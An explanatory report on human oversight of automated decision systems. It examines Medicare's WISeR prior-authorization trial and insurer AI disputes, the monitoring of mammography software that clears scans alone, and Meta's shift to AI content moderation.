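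The agency has serious reasons to check these services. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasteful, and points out that doctors paid for each service have a reason to provide too many. An evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths when Medicare began requiring approval for routine ambulance journeys. A correct refusal can also spare a patient a useless procedure.

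### The path of a request

CMS hired one technology company for each state. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains how these contractors should handle a request:

1. The doctor sends the patient's records to the contractor, either directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims.
2. The contractor uses software to help compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants automatic approvals "wherever possible".
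3. A clinician with relevant expertise must review a request before the contractor can refuse it.
4. The contractor should answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can submit the request again any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

A doctor can also treat the patient without making a request first. The contractor still reviews the claim, but after treatment and before Medicare pays it.

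The contractors have disclosed little about how their software works. An anonymous engineer at one of them told Think Global Health that the software performs much like the text-analysis programs insurers have used for decades. The engineer also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, which contradicts the agency's account. Jeremy Friese, who runs the Oklahoma contractor Humata Health, said Humata approves 88% of requests immediately. A physician and a nurse review the other 12% and approve many of those.

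On paper, this arrangement protects patients well, because the software can approve a request alone but cannot refuse one.

### What a refusal earns

A contractor earns a share of the money Medicare saves when its refusal stands, and nothing when it approves a service. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from average Medicare spending on the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's quality score. The share can reach 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

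If a procedure costs Medicare $4,000 on average and the contractor's final share is 15%, the contractor earns $600 for a refusal that stands. Under the formula quoted in PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*, it loses that payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or if someone wins an appeal.

Losing the payment when a refusal is reversed is a weak deterrent, because the contractor still earns as much as it would have from an approval. If 20% of refusals were reversed, the contractor would still earn an average of $480 per refusal before costs. An appeal also requires a denied claim, which can exist only after the patient has had the treatment. A patient who is refused approval must therefore go ahead with treatment, after a formal warning that Medicare may not pay, before there is a claim to appeal. Otherwise, the refusal stands unless the doctor resubmits the request.

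CMS also relies on other safeguards. Contractors pay to process every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, which CMS says encourages them to decide correctly the first time. The agency also audits decisions, lowers payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can remove a contractor from the trial.

However, EFF found in the agency's reporting guide that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. With a 10% cut, a contractor that issued 900 sound refusals and 100 unjustified ones would earn as much as it would for the 900 alone at the full rate, provided nobody reversed the extra 100. With more than 100 unjustified refusals, it would earn more. The threat of removal may therefore matter more than the pay cut.

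The contractor also pays for the clinician's time, so it keeps more of each payment when reviews are quick. Because CMS pays the contractor rather than the clinician, this incentive reaches the clinician only through workload, targets or bonuses. A contractor that shielded its clinicians from all of these pressures could still get honest reviews.

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, contrasted how WISeR's contractors are paid with how Medicare pays the regional companies that process its claims. The contractors' pay depends on requests that lead to no paid claim, while the regional companies' pay covers the cost of reviewing claims. Medicare already pays some auditors a share of what they recover, but they review claims after the patient has been treated and the claim has been paid.

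GAO concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors and that their technology and pay could affect which claims Medicare pays. It therefore found that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the trial to Congress before the notice took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and did not change what Medicare covers. GAO acknowledged the clinician rule and said the trial's eventual effect on decisions was unclear, so it identified a risk but did not establish that any contractor had refused care for financial gain.

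In July 2026, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to overturn WISeR. The vote followed party lines, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. But the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill in June that would bar spending on WISeR, according to Hanson (2026) in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. That bill stalled, and the temporary law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

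### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the trial and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 additional pages in October. The September records show that two contractors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. The October records include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six contractors about their performance.

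The table combines these records with Humata's own figure and the approval rates for Texas alleged in EFF's lawsuit, which Think Global Health reported.

| State and contractor | Decisions | Problems CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: Virtix Health | Refused more requests than it approved | Blank or incomplete decision letters; "denial patterns that raise questions"; later, missed deadlines |
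| Texas: Cohere Health | 62% approved at first, 84% after human review | – |
| Oklahoma: Humata Health | 88% approved immediately | – |
| Ohio: Innovaccer | Planned to approve everything until its software was ready | Online portal still not working a month after it was due |
| New Jersey: Genzeon | – | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona: Zyter | – | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients by late February |

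Critics compare the Texas figures with an approval rate above 92% in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. The comparison is unfair to WISeR because it covers only services that CMS already suspected were overused, so even perfectly accurate reviewers would probably refuse a larger share of requests.

The Texas figures also leave unclear whether the clinicians' review was meaningful. If the software approved 62 of every 100 requests and clinicians then approved 22 of the other 38, it was. But if 62% is the approval rate in the contractor's first official answers, clinicians had already signed the 38 refusals, more than half of which were later reversed. A contractor could show which reading is correct by publishing the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and the final result separately.

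The contractors mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which joined about a month after the others, said its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said approving every request was "the only path available" because CMS would not delay. Doing so would have cost it its payments for refusals, so the incentive to refuse did not determine everything the contractors did. The release contains no written reply from Virtix.

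### Wrong refusals and late answers

A patient can suffer because a contractor refuses a request that meets the rules (a false positive) or because the answer arrives late. Most of the harm documented so far comes from delay. One request waited 83 days. In an April survey cited by Hanson, Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they once completed in about two weeks. Virtix had to submit a corrective action plan because it missed its 72-hour deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that these findings concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

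Paperwork alone can burden a patient even when the treatment goes ahead. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. On one visit his clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval, so he had to come back about a month later and spent ten hours in total driving for one injection.

Delay is easiest to separate from misclassification in Ohio. In March, a provider there described three patients crying at the bedside because they had heard nothing about a procedure for fractured vertebrae. Another had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on the claim. If Innovaccer was still approving every request, as it had told CMS it would, wrong refusals could not have caused these delays.

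Virtix's refusals are much harder to interpret. Some may have been wrong, and others may have been for treatment Medicare doesn't cover. In others, the patient may have qualified but the doctor left out a document. The contractor would then have classified the file correctly and still kept an eligible patient from getting approval. Blank decision letters make this worse, because a doctor who gets no reason can't tell whether to send a missing document or dispute the judgment.

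It is also hard to tell from individual stories whether a refusal was a mistake. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that 83-year-old Keith Magnuson had been refused treatment for back pain three times since January. The refusals could reflect one mistaken judgment repeated, three incomplete files or a strict rule applied correctly. Refusal counts may also include the same patient more than once, since doctors can resubmit requests.

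Hanson notes that the warning letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care, though they don't rule it out either. CMS told applicants that it might require them to report resubmissions and reversals, and these figures would help if the agency published them with the reason for each refusal. Even then, some harm would have more than one cause, because a clinician working through a backlog has less time to notice that a refusal is wrong.

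### Cigna's batches and UnitedHealth's predictions

Private insurers had faced similar accusations before WISeR. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the listed diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

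Cigna replied that PxDx was simple matching software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the patients had already been treated. Those patients could still be left with the bill. A doctor who signs a batch without reading it doesn't correct any of the software's errors.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in the Eastern District of California. The law firm Reed Smith describes a ruling from that court, apparently in this case, that let key claims against a national insurer proceed even though clinicians had been involved. The court held that automation without adequate human oversight could support the claims, but it had not yet decided whether the patients' account was true.

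The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is more about reviewers' freedom to disagree with the program than the time they spend on each file. The program estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's prediction. Such a target could leave reviewers little room to disagree, however long they studied a file.

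UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff plan care and that the company's medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. In February 2025, a judge allowed the families' contract claims to continue and dismissed most of the others. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* gives 29 April 2026 as the deadline for UnitedHealth to hand over tens of thousands of documents about the program.

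### State laws against refusals by AI alone

California responded to these disputes with SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The law lets health insurers use AI when they judge whether care is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Regulators may inspect the software, which must use information about the individual patient and not rely solely on group data.

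SB 1120's requirement to consider each patient's circumstances matters more than its ban on refusals by AI alone. The ban by itself might let a doctor sign a batch of refusals unread, since a person would technically have made each decision. The requirement makes those refusals illegal. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not make insurers publish how often their clinicians disagree with the software, so a regulator would have to find violations in an insurer's internal records.

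Two of the WISeR states, Arizona and Texas, have similar laws. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's SB 815 bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". It is arguable whether that ban covers software that picks out the files a clinician will probably refuse, though its wording sounds stricter than Arizona's.

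These state laws regulate insurers. Traditional Medicare is a federal programme, so patients in WISeR depend mainly on the clinician rule that CMS wrote into the trial. Federal law also exempts many employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules.

### Evidence that a signature was a review

In its October analysis, EFF questions whether WISeR's clinicians have the time and authority to override the software (summarised in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). CMS says in its published description of the trial that licensed clinicians follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures". CMS would need records of the clinicians' work to show that they reviewed a case, because a job title and a written procedure show only who should review it.

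The time clinicians spend on each refusal is the easiest thing to check. Reviewing 20,000 refusals at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about three months' full-time work for ten clinicians. At the speed reported at Cigna, one doctor could sign them all in under seven hours. CMS could compare each contractor's refusals with its clinicians' paid hours, then use the software's logs to see which documents they opened. Very short times would be strong evidence against a real review, especially where the refusal depends on something missing from the file. Long times are weaker evidence that a real review took place, since a clinician can leave a file open without reading it, or read it carefully and still defer to the software out of automation bias.

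"Overturn rate" can mean how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation or how often someone later reverses the clinicians' refusals. If clinicians almost never reject a recommendation, only an independent check of the same cases can show whether they are assessing the cases or just signing off. Later reversals are a poor measure of accuracy because few people appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases. The UnitedHealth lawsuit, for example, alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first clinician made a mistake, because a resubmission may include a document that clinician never saw.

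A random audit avoids most of these problems. Independent clinicians, paid the same whatever they decide, would judge a sample of refusals using only the records available at the time, without seeing the earlier answer. If they found 40 of 400 refusals wrong, the true share of the contractor's refusals that were wrong would probably be between 7% and 13%. The reporting guide that EFF obtained already describes audits of the contractors, so CMS could publish the results for each contractor.

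A reviewer's power to disagree is harder to measure, but investigators could learn a good deal about it from contractors' internal rules. If a clinician can refuse a request with one click but needs a supervisor's consent to approve it, the system favours refusal. The same is true if managers track approvals as a cost or set targets based on the software's predictions. Investigators could also ask what happened to the clinicians who overrode the software most often.

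CMS could test the effect of payment by giving the same sample of requests to a contractor's clinicians and to clinicians at the regional claims processors, who already do such reviews and whose employers earn nothing extra from a refusal. Only half of each group would see the software's recommendation. If the contractor's clinicians refused more requests than the processors' clinicians when neither group saw the recommendation, the software's advice could not explain the gap, and CMS would have reason to examine how the contractor trains, manages and pays its clinicians.

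## Monitoring a classifier that works alone

When software clears scans alone, a screening programme saves reading time but loses its main source of correct labels. While radiologists still read the scans that the software rated normal, each reading tested the software's rating, and any biopsy that followed showed whether the rating was right.

If people check only the cases a classifier flags, its mistakes on the other cases never enter the records. Accuracy measured on the checked cases is then misleading, because the classifier's own answers determined which cases were checked. Statisticians call this verification bias. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people a month, 100 of whom have a condition, and doctors examine only the people it flags. If a fault cuts its sensitivity from 90% to 70%, it will miss 30 people with the condition each month instead of 10, and the records will not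 show that any of them were missed.

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged and confirmed | 90 | 70 |
| True cases passed, unknown to anyone | 10 | 30 |
| Real sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 100% | 100% |

The only sign of the fault is the drop in confirmed cases from 90 to 70, which a manager could easily attribute to a healthier group of people. If the fault lowers every score, the machine also raises fewer false alarms, so the system may seem better. Monitoring the computers may not reveal the fault either. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's accuracy can decline while standard measures such as processor and memory use stay normal.

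In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists found 45 cancers in scans that Vara's software had tagged as normal. If they had not read those scans, the screening records would have omitted these cancers and shown no errors. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which software cleared low-risk scans under one strategy and two people read every scan under the other. A programme that adopted the first strategy for everyone would lose the comparison that the trial provided.

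Another model could supply the missing labels, but *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, warns that this can spread the labelling model's biases. A second model trained on similar scans may well miss the same faint cancers. Retraining the classifier on its own cleared cases as if they were all normal is the worst option, because it would teach the classifier to repeat its misses.

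### Random audits

The most direct substitute is to have people check a random sample of the cleared cases. Suppose they check n cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If people check 300 cases and find no errors, the limit is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 cases without finding an error.

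Screening needs very large audits because errors are rare. The Norwegian proposal would leave the lowest-scoring scans unread, about 70,000 of every 100,000, and about 16 of those would contain a cancer that radiologists now find. A 1% audit would cover 700 of the unread scans and have an 85% chance of finding none of the 16. If it found none, then by the rule of three the programme could conclude only that the software had missed fewer than about 300 cancers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 16, the programme would have to audit about 12,000 of the unread scans, or 17%.

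The arithmetic also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they spot only half of the cancers the classifier missed, a clean audit of n scans supports a limit of 6/n. Auditors face the same problem as other reviewers, since they would see one cancer in more than 4,000 scans. A programme can measure how many cancers auditors catch by adding scans with known cancers to the audit.

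Auditing the riskiest cases more heavily makes better use of their time. Suppose 10 of the 16 missed cancers are among the 10,000 cleared scans closest to the threshold. Using all 700 audits there would raise the chance of including at least one missed cancer from 15% to about 52%. But the programme would learn nothing about the other 60,000 scans, so it should audit some of those too, and weight the results to account for the different audit rates.

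Programmes can also pool their audits. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 German screenings a month, although The Next Web found a figure of over 150,000 on another company page. If the software cleared 57% of the larger number, as it would have in PRAIM, a 1% audit would reach 30,000 scans in less than two years. At the Norwegian error rate, those scans would contain about seven missed cancers, enough for a rough estimate. But a low national error rate could hide a serious fault at one site.

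In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and call for statistical tests that need fewer labelled cases.

### Waiting for the outcome

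Some missed cancers are eventually found, but in a programme that screens every two years, interval cancers can take up to two years to appear. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn how AI support affected interval cancers in PRAIM.

By the time a screening programme has counted its interval cancers, it may no longer be using the version of the software that missed them. Vara's product went through ten updates during PRAIM's 20 months of screening, and three of them changed the AI models. Records of interval cancers can also be incomplete. When Kelly and colleagues collected old British cases to test Google's mammography system, they found that local databases could lack interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate.

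Even complete records mix the machine's avoidable misses with cancers that nobody could have seen. At the rates in the larger Norwegian study, about 61 of 70,000 women with low-scoring scans would develop an interval cancer even if two radiologists had read every scan. If all 16 additional misses also surfaced before the next screening, the total would be about 77. Chance typically moves a count of 61 by about eight in either direction, so the increase might be barely detectable in one year's figures. Radiologists could review the original scans to separate visible cancers from invisible ones, but knowing where a cancer was makes it easier to see.

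### Drift and early warning signs

An organisation that can't wait for outcomes can track information available the same day, such as the share of cases the machine flags, the spread of its scores and the equipment that produced each image. Changes in it may reveal drift, which is a change in performance after deployment because cases, equipment or behaviour have changed.

Google's mammography system had drifted before it made any clinical decisions. When Kelly and colleagues ran it silently at 12 London screening sites, its eight-year-old threshold led it to flag two to three times as many women as the first human readers did. In those eight years, clinics had installed new scanners and human readers had become more selective. The mix of women screened also differed.

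No outcomes were available after two weeks, so the researchers used the flag rate as a proxy. They raised the threshold to bring the machine's flag rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. At one screening service, the new rate just met the target. At the other, the machine still flagged 10% of women, while the first reader flagged 4.7%. The researchers also thought drift would be difficult to detect because both groups of women varied so much from week to week. The entire run lasted about two months and included only 73 cancers.

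The researchers could set that target because people were still reading every scan. If the machine had been clearing scans alone, they would have had no human flag rate for the same women. A rate of 12% might then have meant a badly placed threshold or an unusual group of women.

The London drift was also easy to notice, because too many flags mean extra work. If the new scanners had lowered the scores, the machine would have missed more cancers, but the clinics would have had fewer women to recall and less reason to investigate. The flag rate can also stay the same while accuracy falls, for example if the machine starts to miss 20 cancers and flags 20 healthy women instead.

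Changes in equipment are a useful warning because an operator can see them before they affect any patient. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of scanner and compared a common threshold with separate ones for each type. The study included only 130 cancers across the three types, so it is better evidence for checking each scanner than for choosing a specific threshold for any of them.

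Monitoring can detect that data has changed without showing whether the change has harmed anyone. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* notes that most research focuses on detecting shifts without assessing their effect on performance. Most correction methods also apply a preset fix without identifying the cause. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate drift, but think that large changes in how scanners produce images may require retraining.

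An operator can also test the machine on cases with known answers, such as scans with confirmed cancers. If the machine clears a scan it used to flag, something has changed in the software, the threshold or the way images reach it. This test gives immediate results and needs no new diagnoses. But it can't detect a problem with a scanner installed last week if all the test scans came from older ones. The operator has to keep adding recent cases, and verification bias affects these too, because nobody has identified the cancers the machine recently missed.

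### Vara's ATMON system

Vara combines several of these signals in a system called ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring, which it credits for its certificate to clear normal scans. ATMON sets and monitors the operating point at each site, meaning the threshold that the software applies there. It also tracks

- changes in mammography hardware,
- the technical health of the system,
- daily performance signals, and
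- the rates of cancer detection and recall.

If these signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara's announcement does not give the limits or how long a change must last to trigger a return.

Sudden, large faults should be easy to detect this way. In PRAIM, a typical site screened about 2,000 women a month. If a new scanner doubled the recall rate from 4% to 8%, the site would recall about 40 women in a week instead of 20, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A fall in cancer detection would take much longer to notice. The table is based on the assumptions that screening normally finds six cancers per 1,000 women and that a fall stands out once it is twice the usual random variation.

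| Fall in cancers found | Women screened before it stands out | Time at a typical site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17,000 | 8 months |
| 10% | 67,000 | Almost 3 years |
| 2.7% | 910,000 | 38 years |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if the software in the Norwegian proposal began to miss twice as many cancers. Pooling data from several sites would shorten the wait if the fault affected all of them. So ATMON's signals may protect a site well against a broken connection or a wrongly set threshold, but a modest rise in missed cancers could go undetected for years unless the programme also audits cleared scans.

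During Vara's seven years of monitoring, radiologists also read the scans that its software classified as normal, so the company could learn about the cancers they found in those scans. A site stops producing that information once it lets the software clear scans without a radiologist. Vara is also offering ATMON to customers who keep full human reading, and their results could partly replace the missing information, especially for sites with the same scanners.

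PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, handles a breach differently. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), the platform tracks calibration and performance gaps between groups of patients. A breach puts the model into silent mode, where staff retest it and roll it back if the problem persists. An advantage of both designs is that people take over the decisions, which also restores some of the labels needed to find out what went wrong.

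### Returning the work to people

A return to full reading protects patients only if there are enough radiologists to do it. In PRAIM, the software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. If a site had stopped reading those scans and kept two readers for the rest, returning to full reading would require 2.3 times as many readings. Reading time would rise less, by about three-quarters at the speeds measured in PRAIM, because normal scans are quick to read. If the site had also moved to a single reader for the remaining scans, as Vara's certificate allows, it would need 4.6 times as many readings.

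If one scanner is at fault, neighbouring sites might lend some readers, but a faulty software update could send many sites back to full reading on the same day. The Next Web reports that Vara's own documents put its share of Germany's organised screening programme at from roughly 50% to more than 60%. Vara's main argument for automation is the shortage of radiologists, so a programme can't assume that spare ones will be available. The programme could keep some radiologists in reserve, which would reduce the savings, or accept that women will wait longer for their results.

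Vara compares its software to an autopilot that handles the long, stable part of a flight and leaves takeoff and landing to the pilots. But pilots know when a landing is coming and practise on every flight. A screening site might go years without returning to full reading, then have to do so without warning. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a type of failure that weakens the people and institutions that would otherwise correct it. Automation would cause such a failure if radiologists lost the skill to take over from the software.

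### Do doctors lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the software was on some days and off on others. The study compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

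Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

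The study was not randomised for this comparison, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients differed somewhat, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. A heavier workload is harder to rule out as a cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the examinations under study in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on how long inspections took.

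Two other results also cast doubt on loss of skill as the only explanation. Doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before its introduction, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier trials had found that such software raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same.

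Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. This could have happened in Sweden's MASAI trial, where the same radiologists read scans for both groups, but nobody has shown that it did.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured skill as the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

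| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the removal differed significantly from its results before AI. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. The doctors estimated polyp sizes themselves, and the study lasted long enough for their skills to change for other reasons.

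Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might become less attentive while AI is part of their routine and recover once they stop using it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced. In an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

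The Polish study is the closer comparison for a screening site that suddenly returns to full reading, because the site's readers would have been relying on the software until that day. The Norwegian results give some reason to hope that any loss would be temporary. But doctors in both studies still examined every patient themselves, so neither study tested what happens when software clears normal scans. Radiologists would then no longer see most of those scans, and new radiologists might never learn to read at the old pace.

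A programme could keep its readers in practice and collect labels by giving them a random tenth of the cleared scans, unmarked and mixed with the others they read. If the software had missed 16 cancers in 70,000 cleared scans, that tenth would include at least one of them 81% of the time, though a radiologist would still have to spot it. The programme would lose a tenth of the reduction in readings.

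## Content moderation after reviewers are cut: mistakes at scale and appeals

Unlike women whose cancers were missed by screening software, people usually find out quickly when a platform wrongly removes their post or account, and some complain. On a platform with fewer reviewers, those complaints become one of the main ways to discover mistakes, provided that someone able to recognise a mistake looks at them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent 2026 replacing reviewers with large language models, and disagrees with some of its users and employees about the result.

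### How Meta replaced its reviewers

Software already made most of Facebook's removals before 2026. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Software made 19.3 million of them (81%), but the share varied greatly from rule to rule.

| Rule | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
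| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

People still made most of the removals that depend heavily on context, such as whether a threat is a joke between friends.

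Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026) that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content moderation "over the next few years". It planned to deploy these systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one company that has supplied moderators.

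Meta also reported that, in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. The other results concerned impersonation, stolen accounts and fake shopping sites. None of the results was about bullying, hateful conduct or incitement, where people had done most of the moderation.

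According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would continue to make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, and to inform the police when the law requires it.

The change was faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denied this.

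Meta announced in the spring that it would lay off about a tenth of its workforce. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a wider plan that Reuters uncovered, to shrink many teams by 60% on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the layoffs included people who had judged accounts and handled appeals.

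In November, Meta employees described the results to the Guardian as "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary of their account, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, some moderation teams had half their former staff, and one employee who tried to raise a problem with certain teams found that they no longer existed. The employees said that the AI handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and wrongly removed posts, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

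bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group can count only the cases it learns about, so some of the increase may come from more people reporting them.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

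Meta rejected the employees' account. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10% more actual violations.

Meta did not say in that statement how many posts were in the tests, how it chose them or which languages they were in. It also did not say which humans the systems had beaten. Contractors working quickly through a queue would be easier to beat than senior specialists. It is also unclear which model Meta tested, because it had quoted the same two figures in June, shortly after it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

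Before deployment, Meta compares its systems' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If the company also used this method to decide what counted as a mistake here, a mistake means a disagreement with those reviewers, and other people might reject their reading of a disputed rule.

The 13% figure also has no baseline. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and reviewers make 10 of them for every 100 correct removals, the AI would make 8.7 for every 110 correct removals. The share of removals that are correct, which Meta calls precision, would rise from 91% to 93%, and about one removal in 14 would still be wrong.

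Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts actual precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means about one Facebook removal in 11 was wrong. These figures cover decisions by people and older tools as well as by the new models, and they too depend on Meta's own staff. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label a sample of removals, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements.

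A platform can reduce wrongful removals by searching for fewer kinds of violation. In 2025, Meta focused its automatic searches on illegal content and the most serious violations. Meta reported that year that its effort to reduce wrongful removals had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to The Post Millennial. However, a platform that narrows its searches will probably leave up more of the violations it no longer looks for.

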